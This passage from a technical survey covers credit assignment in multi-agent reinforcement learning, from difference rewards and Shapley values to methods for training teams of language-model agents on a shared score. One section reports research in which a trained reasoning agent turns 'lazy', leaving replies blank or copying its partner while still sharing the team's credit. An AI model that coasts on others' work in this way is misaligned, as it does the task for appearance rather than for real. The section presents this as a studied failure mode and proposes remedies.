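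The evidence from other tasks is less favourable. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests on box-pushing and similar tasks, many of the leading StarCraft methods did worse than standard ones. Agents that explore separately rarely happen to push a box at the same moment, and a better mixing function cannot learn the value of a joint action that the team has hardly ever tried.

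## What can no way of dividing credit guarantee?

Credits that always add up to the global objective G, so that they total 14 if the team earned 14, usually give some agent a reason to lower G. Requiring credits to add up this way seems natural, and the values that VDN learns for its agents similarly add up to its estimate of the team's result. Aligned credits give no agent a reason to lower G, but the team can still settle on a poor joint action that no agent can improve alone.

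### Credits that add up to the total

A division of credit is balanced if the agents' private rewards add up to G for every joint action. The table compares difference rewards with a balanced division for the two survey robots, where site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 4. In the balanced division, robots at the same site split its value equally.

| Robots' choices | G | Difference rewards | Sum | Equal shares | Sum |
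|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at each site | 14 | 10 and 4 | 14 | 10 and 4 | 14 |
| Both at A | 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| Both at B | 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 4 |

As before, equal shares keep both robots at A, while difference rewards send one to B and raise G to 14. But the difference rewards are not balanced.

No way of splitting the site's value between the robots aligns their rewards with G. When both robots are at A, either one would raise G by moving to B, so an aligned reward must also rise for the robot that moves. A robot alone at B gets 4, so each robot's share of A must be less than 4. The two shares would then total less than 8, but they have to add up to 10.

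A misaligned division can still lead to the best result in a particular task. If Robot 1 always takes the whole value of a shared site, Robot 2 leaves A for B and G reaches 14. But if Robot 2 can reach only A, Robot 1 leaves B, where it earns 4, to take the 10 at A, and G falls from 14 to 10. Any split of the 10 gives one robot at least 5, which is more than the 4 at B, so the division fails if only that robot can choose between sites.

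In *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, Marden and Wierman (2013) prove more generally that no design can ensure that the best joint action is an equilibrium if private rewards must be local, balanced and scalable to many different tasks. They get around this by adding a state, which can carry information from earlier choices. For the robots, a record of which one reached each site first would be enough. If the first arrival keeps the site's whole value, a robot at B gains nothing by joining its partner at A.

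Balanced shares can also be too small. Suppose it takes two robots to lift a load worth 10, but Robot 1 could do another job worth 6 by itself. An equal share of the load is 5, so Robot 1 leaves and G falls from 10 to 6. The difference reward for each robot is 10, because neither could lift the load alone. Robot 1 therefore stays, but the credits add up to 20.

One simple exception is to give each of n agents G/n. *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that this division is balanced and leaves every agent with the same objective as the team reward. But G/n is no easier to learn from than G.

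Difference rewards are easier to learn from, but they can rarely be balanced. Let h_i be the term subtracted from agent i's reward. If such rewards added up to G, then

(n − 1)·G(a) = Σ h_i(a_-i)

For two robots, difference rewards can be balanced only if G is a function of Robot 1's choice plus a function of Robot 2's. G(A, A) + G(B, B) would then equal G(A, B) + G(B, A), but the two sums are 14 and 28, so difference rewards can't be balanced here.

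### Holmström's theorem

Dividing G equally is no longer enough if each agent also bears a burden that G leaves out. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, the economist Bengt Holmström (1982) studied this problem for people who dislike effort and whose employer sees only the team's total output. He proved that no rule for sharing the whole output among the team can make the efficient levels of effort a Nash equilibrium.

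Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on the theorem, gives a short argument. Let x be the team's output, v_i the cost of agent i's effort and s_i(x) the agent's pay. At the efficient level, a little more effort adds as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i)

The agent, however, compares that cost with the change in its own pay, and stops where

s_i′(x) · ∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i)

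Both equations hold only if s_i′(x) = 1, so each agent has to receive the full value of any extra output. With n agents, total pay would then rise by n for every extra unit produced, but shares of the output can rise by only 1 in total.

For example, suppose an hour of anyone's work adds 10 to output, and working *a* hours costs that person *a*²/2. The efficient amount is ten hours each. Two equal partners each keep 5 of every 10 they produce, so they stop after five hours and achieve 75% of the possible surplus. Ten equal partners stop after one hour and achieve 19%.

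Border points out that this argument covers only pay that changes smoothly with output. The full proof also rules out sudden fines and bonuses. Suppose output falls slightly short, by ε. Nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut every member's pay by at least as much as that member could have saved by slacking. Near the efficient point each saving is about ε, so the total pay of the n members has to fall by about nε. But a balanced rule can cut total pay by only ε, the amount output fell.

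The theorem does not apply if the team gives up balance. In the example with two partners, the efficient output is 200. Suppose each partner gets 90 if output reaches 200 and nothing otherwise. Each then works ten hours if the other does too. Both doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither would reach the target alone for a payment of 90. Someone outside the team has to keep the remaining 20, or the whole output if the team misses its target. Holmström saw this as a role for an owner who does not do the work, and as a possible advantage of firms over partnerships.

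Another solution is to use better information. *How to share it out* (2017) describes a rule that distributes the entire output and still leads to efficient effort. The rule requires some measure of individual effort, such as a ranking of the partners, so it doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem.

### Groves payments

Economists face a similar conflict when people can misstate what an outcome is worth to them. In 1973 Theodore Groves proposed paying each person the value that everyone else gets from the outcome, minus an amount that the person's own report cannot affect. The payment plus the person's own value equals the whole group's value minus that amount, which has the same form as a difference reward. Each person therefore does best when the group does, and gains nothing by lying.

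Garrido-Merchán illustrates the best-known version with an auction of two items. Bidder 1 values item A at 6, Bidder 2 values item B at 5, and Bidder 3 values the pair at 9. None of them values anything else. The best allocation gives A to Bidder 1 and B to Bidder 2, for a total value of 11.

Without Bidder 1, the others could get a total of 9 if Bidder 3 received both items. With Bidder 1 present they get 5, so Bidder 1 pays the difference of 4 and keeps a gain of 2. Similarly, Bidder 2 pays 3 and Bidder 3 pays nothing. The subtracted term differs slightly from the one in a difference reward because it assumes the others can reorganise after Bidder 1 leaves, while a difference reward keeps their actions fixed.

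The payments total 7, and the bidders can't share that money among themselves without creating a reason to lie. If they split it equally, Bidder 1 could report a value of 4.01 instead of 6. It would still win A and pay 4, but Bidder 2's payment would rise from 3 to 4.99, and Bidder 1 would gain a third of the increase. Bidders have a reason to report honestly only if the money leaves the group or goes to someone whose report doesn't affect the amount.

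### When credits have to balance

The credits given to artificial agents don't have to add up to the value of what the agents achieve, because reward signals aren't money. A designer can give two robots a reward of 10 each for a load worth 10 without paying for the extra 10. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) calls the balance requirement "unwarranted" in the design of such systems and reports that dropping it allows better performance.

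The designer can also avoid the conflict in Holmström's theorem by including every robot's energy use in G. This works only in the kind of system Tumer and Wolpert describe, where the designer can assign private rewards freely instead of adding incentives to interests the agents already have.

Balance matters again when credits become payments. A market has to pay its sellers out of what its buyers spend, and a company may have a fixed budget to divide among the services its agents use. If several firms own the agents, their shares cannot add up to more than the total revenue.

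Another problem with separate owners is that a group of them may do better by leaving. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of three agents with a total of 1 to divide, where any two can earn 1 together and one alone earns nothing. To keep every pair from leaving, each pair must receive at least 1, so the three pairs' totals must add up to at least 3. But each agent belongs to two pairs, so those totals add up to twice the 1 available, or 2. No division can therefore satisfy every pair.

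### The Shapley value

The best-known balanced division is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. If both robots are at A, the first to join adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of 5. The equal shares in the robot example are therefore Shapley values.

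In symbols, agent i receives

φ_i = Σ_C [|C|!·(n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where C ranges over every group that agent i could join, including the empty one, and |C| is the number of agents in it. The value v(C) is what the team would achieve if only the agents in C took part. For learning agents, a designer can define it as the result when everyone outside C takes a default action.

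As Garrido-Merchán explains, the Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- The credits add up to the team's total.
- An agent that never changes the result gets nothing.
- Agents that make the same contribution get the same credit.
- The credit for two tasks combined is the sum of the credits for each.

Difference rewards with absence as the default meet all of these conditions except the first, because they count only what an agent adds when it joins last. In Garrido-Merchán's example, three agents earn 4, 4 and 1 alone. The first two earn 11 as a pair, the third and either of the others earn 8 as a pair, and all three earn 14 together. The difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15, while the Shapley values are 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which add up to 14. Difference rewards count the benefit of working together more than once in this example, but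 they don't count the shared data at all for two robots at one site.

Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical, because n agents can form 2^n groups. Ten agents can form 1,024 groups, and 30 can form over a billion. A difference reward needs only two values of G, however many agents there are. Some tasks do have a shortcut for the Shapley value. For a site that counts only once, each visitor's share is the site's value divided by the number of visitors.

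In other cases a designer can sample random orders of joining. With 20 agents, 100 random orders require about 2,000 values of v instead of a million. The estimates still add up exactly to the total, because the contributions within each order do. But each estimate can be noisy. If 20 robots crowd onto a site worth 10, each one's true share is 0.5, and 100 orders estimate it with a standard error of about 0.22.

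Sampling doesn't show what a smaller group would have achieved, so a learning method also has to estimate that. Wang and colleagues trained a function to predict directly how much an agent adds to a group, because they judged that training separate value functions for the group with and without the agent, then subtracting one from the other, would be difficult and unstable. They used the resulting credits to update each agent's policy in simulated navigation, hunting and traffic tasks. Their agents learned significantly faster than agents trained with COMA and several other methods.

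Wang and colleagues also argue that Shapley credits guarantee the best global result. They rely on a theorem about tasks in which an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The survey robots don't meet this condition, since the first can add 10 and the second at most 4. In the robots' task, Shapley credits lead both robots to A.

### Which divisions allow agents to settle

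Some balanced divisions have no equilibrium. Suppose Robot 1 has a camera and Robot 2 doesn't, and there are two identical sites, each worth 4 if the camera reaches it. Robots at the same site split its value equally. Robot 2 follows Robot 1 to get a reward of 2, and Robot 1 moves away to get 4 instead of 2. Robot 2 then follows again, so the robots never settle. The Shapley value would give Robot 2 nothing, because it adds nothing, so Robot 2 would have no reason to follow.

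*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) identifies exactly which divisions avoid this problem. It considers tasks in which G is a sum over separate resources, such as sites or roads, and only the agents that use a resource share its value. A balanced division that guarantees an equilibrium for every possible set of resources and choices must be a Shapley value or a weighted version of one. The weights can give some agents larger shares or priority over others.

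These divisions work because they turn the task into a potential game, or a close variant of one. In a potential game, a single function of the joint action, called the potential, changes by the same amount as an agent's private reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. If agents change their actions one at a time, and only when it benefits them, the potential rises with every change. They therefore never return to an earlier joint action, and if the number of joint actions is finite, they must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

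With difference rewards, the potential is G itself, but with equal shares the robots raise a different potential function. Its value is 14 with one robot at each site, 15 with both at A and 6 with both at B. The robots reliably reach its maximum by both choosing A, which is the wrong joint action.

The loss can approach half of the best possible G. Suppose each of ten robots can visit either a shared site worth 10 or its own private site worth 0.99. A robot always earns at least 1 at the shared site, so all ten go there and G is 10. If nine of them went to their private sites, G would be 18.91. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that, for some forms of G, every choice of weights has some task in which even the best equilibrium achieves only half of the best possible G.

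### What aligned credit cannot secure

Difference rewards always make the best joint action an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. Suppose Robot 1 can visit site A, worth 10, or site B, now worth 9. Robot 2 can visit A or site C, worth 0.1.

| | Robot 2 at A | Robot 2 at C |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 at A | 10 | 10.1 |
| Robot 1 at B | 19 | 9.1 |

If Robot 1 is at A and Robot 2 is at C, G is 10.1. Robot 1 would lower it to 9.1 by moving to B, and Robot 2 would lower it to 10 by moving to A. Every aligned reward discourages each of these moves, so the robots stay where they are, although making both moves at once would raise G to 19. The climbing game has the same trap, but with penalties.

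Equal shares failed in the original task but succeed here. Robot 2 earns 0.1 at C, so it moves to A for a share of 5. This cuts Robot 1's share from 10 to 5, so Robot 1 moves to B for 9, which raises G to 19. An aligned reward would have prevented Robot 2's move, because that move lowered G from 10.1 to 10.

| Task | Best possible G | G at equilibrium, difference rewards | G at equilibrium, equal shares |
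|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots choose between A (10) and B (4) | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Robot 1 chooses A (10) or B (9), Robot 2 chooses A or C (0.1) | 19 | 10.1 or 19 | 19 |

*Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* analyses this trade-off for tasks in which agents choose what to cover. Rewards that improve the worst equilibrium can make the best one worse. The designer can overcome this by giving the agents one more piece of information about the whole system.

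### A guarantee of one half

How bad can an equilibrium be? In 2002 Adrian Vetta proved that, under certain conditions, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible G. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, set out the conditions:

- Extra actions never lower G.
- G has diminishing returns, so an action adds no more to a larger set of actions than to a smaller one. This property is called submodularity.
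- Each agent's private reward is at least as large as the amount G would lose if the agent dropped out.
- The private rewards add up to no more than G.

Both difference rewards, with absence as the default, and equal shares meet these conditions when the robots visit sites that count only once.

The proof compares the equilibrium with the best plan. If every robot stayed where it is at equilibrium and an extra copy of it went to its place in the best plan, the result would be at least as good as the best plan, because extra visits never lower G. With diminishing returns, each copy adds no more than the original robot would have earned by moving there itself. No robot can earn more by moving at equilibrium, so the original already earns at least that much. The originals' rewards add up to no more than the equilibrium's G, so the copies can't add more than that either. The best plan is therefore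 worth at most twice the equilibrium's G.

In the equilibrium worth 10.1, the first robot's copy goes to B and adds 9, and the second's goes to A and adds 0. The original robots already earn more than that, 10 and 0.1 respectively. The proof therefore guarantees that the best plan is worth at most 20.2, and its actual value is 19.

Vetta also gave a sharper guarantee, that every equilibrium achieves at least 1/(1 + c) of the best result, where c is the largest fraction of an action's value that overlap with other actions can remove. If overlap can remove at most 30%, the guarantee is 77%. At the survey sites, overlap can remove an action's whole value, so c is 1 and the guarantee stays at one half. Liu and colleagues proved that the guarantee improves if agents form groups that choose their actions jointly.

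Without diminishing returns, an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. For example, if lifting a load takes two robots, G can stay at 0 under any aligned reward, because neither robot gains by going to the load alone.

### Escaping a poor equilibrium with noise

Like simulated annealing, log-linear learning helps agents escape a poor equilibrium by having them sometimes choose a worse action. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action while the others keep theirs. That agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(G/T), where G is the result the action would bring and T is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is.

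Difference rewards give the same probabilities as G, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's action. In the long run, the fraction of time the agents spend at each joint action is also proportional to e^(G/T), so at low temperatures they spend nearly all their time at the best joint action.

The table shows the result for the two robots that can get stuck at 10.1. The last column gives the average number of decisions they need to reach 19 for the first time.

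| Temperature | Long-run share of time at G = 19 | Decisions needed to reach it from G = 10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 6 |
| 1 | 99.97% | 6 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 15 |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | about 88,000 |

Less noise keeps the robots at the best joint action once they find it, but too little noise makes the search for it very slow. These robots can escape fairly easily because they only have to pass through a joint action where G is 10. In the climbing game, agents at a joint action worth 7 have to pass through one worth 0 to reach the one worth 11, so escape takes much longer at the same temperature.

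The rule also requires each agent to know what every alternative action would bring, and this counterfactual information is hard to obtain outside a simulator. It favours the joint action with the highest potential, whatever the potential is. If the original two robots received equal shares, the noise would help them find the joint action in which both go to A.

### When the problem itself is hard

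For some tasks, no known algorithm can reliably find a good joint action in reasonable time. Roughgarden's *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria* shows that better rewards usually can't overcome this difficulty. If it is hard to compute a joint action within some factor of the best, then no practical choice of private rewards can guarantee that every equilibrium is within that factor.

In traffic, for example, suppose it is computationally hard to tell whether a network's lowest possible total delay is 100 or at least 200, and suppose private rewards could guarantee equilibria with less than twice the lowest delay. Anyone shown an equilibrium could then quickly check it and add up the delays. A total below 200 would prove that the lowest possible total is 100, and a total of 200 or more would prove that it is at least 200. Short proofs of both answers would contradict NP ≠ coNP, a standard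 assumption in complexity theory.

The result applies to many different private rewards because the argument depends on the underlying task. It requires that an equilibrium exists and can be checked efficiently. Under related assumptions, Roughgarden extends the argument to other kinds of equilibrium, including those in which agents choose at random.

Planning becomes harder still when agents act over many steps and each sees only part of the situation. Suppose two agents each have two possible actions and receive one of two observations after every step. Each agent's plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations. Over five steps, a plan contains 31 separate decisions, so each agent has about two billion possible plans, and there are more than four quintillion pairs of plans.

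Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in the early 2000s that finding the best pair of plans is NEXP-complete, even when the planner knows exactly how the environment works. Provably, no algorithm can solve every instance of an NEXP-complete problem in time polynomial in the instance's size. By contrast, a single agent that sees the whole situation can find its best plan efficiently by working backwards from the last step.

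The two agents in Bernstein and colleagues' problem already share the same objective, so the difficulty comes from having to coordinate without knowing what the other agent has seen, not from misaligned rewards. But these are worst-case results, and they don't show that every team faces such a hard problem. A task may be much easier if each agent affects only a few neighbours, if the agents can share their observations, or if the team needs only a good joint action rather than the best one.

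## How are teams of language models trained from one shared result?

Language model agents can tell one another what they have observed, which makes it easier to plan when each agent sees different information. But developers usually train them on one score for the team's final output. In a typical team, one agent writes a plan, another writes a solution, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the score doesn't show whether the plan or the solution caused the error.

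### Whole messages as actions

A language model writes a message as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A designer can treat either each token or the whole message as one action. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that single tokens offer fewer choices at each step but turn a task into a very long series of decisions, while whole messages involve only a few decisions, each with an enormous number of options. The paper uses whole messages, partly because a reward for a single token is often uninformative. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) also treats a whole message as one action.

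This choice makes some of the earlier methods impractical. With 100,000 possible tokens, even a ten-token message has 10^50 possible versions. COMA calculates an agent's credit by averaging over every action it could have taken, and value factorisation needs a value for each action to find the best one. Both would have to cover every possible message, so researchers compare a small sample of messages instead.

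### The same score for every agent

Liu and colleagues' method, MAGRPO, adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a technique for training a single language model. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares each attempt's score with the group's average. This average replaces a critic. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports that a central critic takes a lot of compute and is unstable at the scale of large language models.

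In MAGRPO, the whole team makes m attempts at the same task. If R_j is the team's score on attempt j, every agent learns from the same advantage:

A_j = R_j − (R_1 + … + R_m)/m

Training makes every message in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above average and less likely if it scored below. Some versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

The table shows four attempts by a planner and a solver.

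| Attempt | Plan | Solution | Score | Advantage for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Correct | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Good | Arithmetic slip | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Poor | Correct despite the plan | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | Poor | Wrong | 0 | −0.5 |

The planner learns nothing from these attempts because its good and poor plans receive the same total credit. Over many attempts the good plan would receive more credit, but MAGRPO's training signal is as noisy as any other team reward.

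Liu and colleagues tested MAGRPO with two small models that wrote a short and a detailed summary of the same post. The trained pair scored 94.5%, compared with 36.7% for a single untrained model and at most 23.2% for untrained pairs. When the models instead wrote two parts of a scientific paper's introduction, the trained pair scored 93.1%, and an untrained pair in which the second agent read the first one's text scored 87.7%. The score measured simple features such as length, shared vocabulary and transition words, and only the MAGRPO agents had trained on it. The results show that two agents can learn from a shared score, but not how well they would learn if each received separate credit.

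Another problem arises when agents act in different attempts. Suppose a repair agent acts only when a first draft fails. Out of eight attempts, four drafts pass immediately, and the repair agent fixes one of the other four. The team's average score is 0.625, so the successful repair gets an advantage of +0.375 and each failed one gets −0.625. Most of the repair agent's messages get negative advantages because it works only on the hard cases. Using the team average lowers the advantages of good and bad repairs equally, so the effect cancels over many attempts, but it makes the updates noisier.

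*Dr. MAS* (2026) addresses this by normalising each agent's advantages separately. The repair agent's average reward is 0.25, so it would get +0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), reports that ordinary GRPO was unstable in multi-agent settings and that separate normalisation restored convergence.

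Longer conversations also weaken the comparison. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that conversations in different attempts diverge, so after a few turns the agents may be responding to different prompts. A message may then score above average only because the conversation had already gone well. Giving each whole attempt a single score is still common despite these problems. For example, *DecArena* (November 2026), a benchmark for large decentralised teams, trains agents by comparing eight complete attempts at each task.

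### How a language-model agent becomes lazy

A shared score can also leave one agent doing almost all the work. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in ReMA, an existing system in which two agents take turns working on each mathematics problem. A "meta-thinking" agent sets intermediate goals and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both are the same model with different instructions, and every turn receives credit for the final result.

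After training, the reasoning agent often left its replies blank, or copied or summarised what the other agent had written. Sharing one policy had helped prevent laziness in Sunehag and colleagues' maze games but did not prevent it here, perhaps because the different instructions let the same model behave differently in each role.

To measure a message's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to that message and checked how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. The table shows scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, for teams built on a model with 7 billion parameters.

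| Team | MATH500 score | Reasoning agent's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 | Substantial |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 | Much lower |
| ReMA with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6 | Higher, but below the untrained level |
| Trained with the remedy, Dr. MAMR | 78.4 | Rose during training |

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is only three problems, so it is weak evidence that training made the team worse. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a shared reward raised the score from 74.4 to 75.4 in a similar experiment with the same base model. During ReMA's training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the other agent's grew, which is stronger evidence of laziness.

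### Credit or the loss formula?

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness partly to ReMA's training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the exchange to keep long exchanges from dominating. Suppose two successful exchanges begin the same way and both have an advantage of +1, but one takes two turns and the other four. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short exchange and 1/4 in the long one, so the choice that led to the short exchange is reinforced twice as strongly. Lazy exchanges did have fewer turns early in training.

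This argument holds only for exchanges that do better than average. Zhang and colleagues write that the shorter of two failed exchanges is also penalised less, but their formula penalises each of its turns more. With an advantage of −1, each turn in the short exchange gets −1/2 and each turn in the long one gets −1/4. If an exchange's length is unrelated to its success, the extra reinforcement and the extra penalties cancel on average. Averaging over turns can therefore contribute to laziness, but it doesn't always favour short exchanges.

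Dr. MAMR removes the averaging over turns, adds credit for influencing the next message, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. It steadies the influence estimates by averaging them over messages with similar meanings from different attempts. The table gives the average score on four benchmarks when Zhang and colleagues left out one change at a time.

| Version | Average score |
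|---|---|
| ReMA | 41.0 |
| Dr. MAMR without credit for influence | 43.6 |
| Dr. MAMR with averaging over turns | 45.0 |
| One model trained alone with GRPO | 46.2 |
| Dr. MAMR without restarts | 47.2 |
| Full Dr. MAMR | 50.0 |

Restoring the averaging lowered the score by 5.0 points, and removing the credit for influence lowered it by 6.4. The loss formula therefore appears to matter almost as much as the separate credit. The effects can't be added, because the three separate drops total 14.3 points while the full method gains only 9.1 over ReMA. The estimates are also rough, since one of the four benchmarks has only 30 problems. The two-agent team did better than the single model only when it had both changes.

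Influence is also an imperfect measure of contribution, because a misleading message can greatly change the next one and make the answer worse. Dr. MAMR adds the influence credit to the credit for the final result, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Replaying the conversation

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, make use of the fact that a program can restore a text conversation to an earlier point. Their method, C3, estimates the value of a message in four steps:

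1. Reset the conversation to the point just before the message.
2. Have the same agent write several alternatives from the same context.
3. Let the later agents continue from each alternative to the end, one or more times, and score each result.
4. Compare each alternative's average score with the average for the other alternatives.

Suppose the good plan from the earlier table leads to a correct answer in three out of four continuations and the poor plan does so in one out of four. Their averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so the good plan gets an advantage of +0.5 and the poor one gets −0.5. The solver can learn from the same runs, because each solution can be compared with the other three written from the same plan.

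Reusing each plan for several solutions reduces the text needed. Two plans with four solutions each take ten messages, while eight separate attempts by a team of two take sixteen.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting credit "exact", meaning that it has random error but no systematic error. This holds if the record contains everything that could affect the rest of the run, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. The program can resample any random part of the system, which adds only random error. The guarantee fails if something relevant is missing from the record. For example, if an agent has deleted a file or bought the last ticket on a website, restoring the text does not restore the file or the ticket.

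With n alternatives and c continuations of each, the random error in one alternative's credit has variance

σ²·n / (c·(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the score among continuations of the same message. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. With four alternatives, four continuations each and a final answer that is right half the time, the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the credit for a single message is still quite noisy.

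Chen and colleagues tested the method in a two-agent team by ranking alternatives using four continuations of each. They compared this ranking with a reference based on 16 new continuations. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73, so 0.69 was close to the highest value this test could show. A critic trained on the same conversations reached only 0.29, and it still fell short of the method when trained on two or four times as much data.

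Chen and colleagues then trained two-agent teams with each method, using five training runs per method and limiting messages to 512 tokens.

| Benchmark | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| CMATH | 95.3 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| GSM8K | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.4 |

C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 points on MATH500 but by little or nothing on the two easier benchmarks, where every method scored above 92%. In a second test with a limit of 2,048 tokens and a different set of benchmarks, C3 improved on the untrained team by 2.26 points on average and MAPPO by 1.17. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO. This second test is weaker evidence because it used only one trained team per method.

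### Removing an agent from the conversation

Another way to measure an agent's contribution is to remove the agent and see how the result changes. Li and colleagues' method, CCPO, does this for a team in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the score the Solver gets by answering alone. This credit resembles a difference reward with the Thinker's absence as the default, except that the Solver writes a new answer instead of repeating its old one.

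Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence rather than the value of its particular message. Suppose the Solver is right 50% of the time alone, 60% with a typical plan from the Thinker and 55% with today's plan. Removing the Thinker gives today's plan a credit of +5 points. C3 would give it −5, because it compares today's plan with the Thinker's typical plan.

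The two credits differ by the same 10 points for every plan, so they rank the Thinker's plans in the same order. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver's separate score leaves the average policy update unchanged, provided that score doesn't depend on the Thinker's current message. The offset matters more when a designer compares credit across agents or points in the conversation, because it varies between them and running more trials doesn't reduce it.

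CCPO's results were mixed. It beat the shared reward on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points for four models. On AMC23, a smaller set of problems, three of those models gained at least 10 points and one lost 12.5. With a different optimiser, one model scored 84.4 on MATH500 under CCPO and 87.0 under the shared reward. CCPO also needed extra checks of the Solver's separate answers, so the two methods did not use the same amount of computation.

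Li and colleagues also tested SEPO, in which the agents rate their own contributions and each other's. The final answer still determines most of the reward, which the ratings adjust slightly. An agent that rates itself highly can get more of the credit, but it also takes more of the blame if the answer is wrong. SEPO matched or slightly beat the shared reward on MATH500, but its results elsewhere were mixed.

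### Fitting a model to the scores

C3 has to score every replayed conversation, which takes a lot of computing or time if the score comes from a large model, a person or a long test. Deshmukh and colleagues designed COSAC to estimate credit from the scores the team already has.

They started from Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility, which keeps all the other agents' actions fixed. When agents act in turn, the later ones may respond to a change, so keeping their messages fixed would give the wrong comparison. The sequential aristocrat utility keeps only the earlier messages fixed:

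A_k = E[R given everything up to and including agent k's message] − E[R given only the earlier messages]

Here E means the expected value and R is the team's score. C3 estimates the same quantity by replaying the conversation.

COSAC instead fits a simple model to the scores from a batch of attempts. In its basic form, the model gives each agent's action a value and adds these values to predict the score. COSAC fits the values with ridge regression, a standard method that keeps them from becoming extreme when there are few data. It then generates new messages from the later agents and predicts their scores with the fitted model rather than the real test.

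This divides an agent's credit into a direct effect and an effect on later agents. Suppose a planner chooses between plans P and Q equally often. The fitted values are 1 for P and 0 for Q, and the coder's solution is worth 4 if it is thorough and 0 otherwise. The coder writes a thorough solution 90% of the time after P and 50% of the time after Q.

| Part of the credit for choosing P | With P | Average over P and Q | Difference |
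|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Effect on the coder | 3.6 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| Total | 4.6 | 3.3 | +1.3 |

More than half of the credit for P comes from its effect on the coder. A method that kept the coder's message fixed would miss this part.

In the simplified choice problems, COSAC helped teams of ten agents, but MAGRPO did slightly better than COSAC with two agents and about equally well with four.

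Deshmukh and colleagues also trained teams of four small language models on ten science questions. When the reward was for agreeing on the correct answer, COSAC lowered the reward lost during training by 17% and reached a final score of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for MAGRPO. When the reward counted only each agent's own correct answers, MAGRPO's final score was slightly higher.

In a coding test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked in turn, and only the final program received a score. COSAC lowered the reward lost during training by 61%. One of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of that gain, and without it the reduction was 24%. COSAC and the method it was compared with reached the same final score in 22 of the 30 paired runs, so COSAC mainly helped some teams learn sooner.

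Like VDN's sum, a model that only adds up separate values fails when an agent's best action depends on another agent's choice. Deshmukh and colleagues showed this with two agents that earned +1 if their choices were both odd or both even and −1 otherwise. The basic model did worse than MAGRPO, with a normalised loss of 0.144 compared with 0.104. Adding a separate value for each pair of actions reduced the loss to 0.084.

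Adding pairs becomes difficult in a large team. If the program sorts each agent's messages into ten types, a team of four has 600 possible pairs and a team of 100 has 495,000. The types also have to capture the differences that affect the result. In the coding test, the program grouped messages by a numerical summary of their meaning, which might put a correct program and one with a small but fatal bug in the same group.

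The evidence on C3 conflicts. Chen and colleagues found that it clearly beat MAGRPO, while Deshmukh and colleagues found that it did worse on both choice problems and science questions. In the choice problems, Deshmukh and colleagues gave every method the same number of scores, and C3 used many of them on replays, which left fewer policy updates. Chen and colleagues also used equal numbers of runs, but arranged them so that the two agents could learn from the same replays. How a designer allocates a fixed number of scores or runs may therefore matter as much as how accurate the credit is.

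### Costs and assumptions

Chen and colleagues describe other ways to divide the credit. SHARP uses Shapley values, and MAPPA has an AI model score each action. AT-GRPO, the method in *Stronger-MAS*, compares several messages from the same context, as C3 does. AT-GRPO scores each message immediately and continues only from the best one, so it needs a useful way to judge messages before the task is finished.

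| Method | Where the credit comes from | Main extra cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO | The team's score | None | Enough attempts to average out the other agents' noise |
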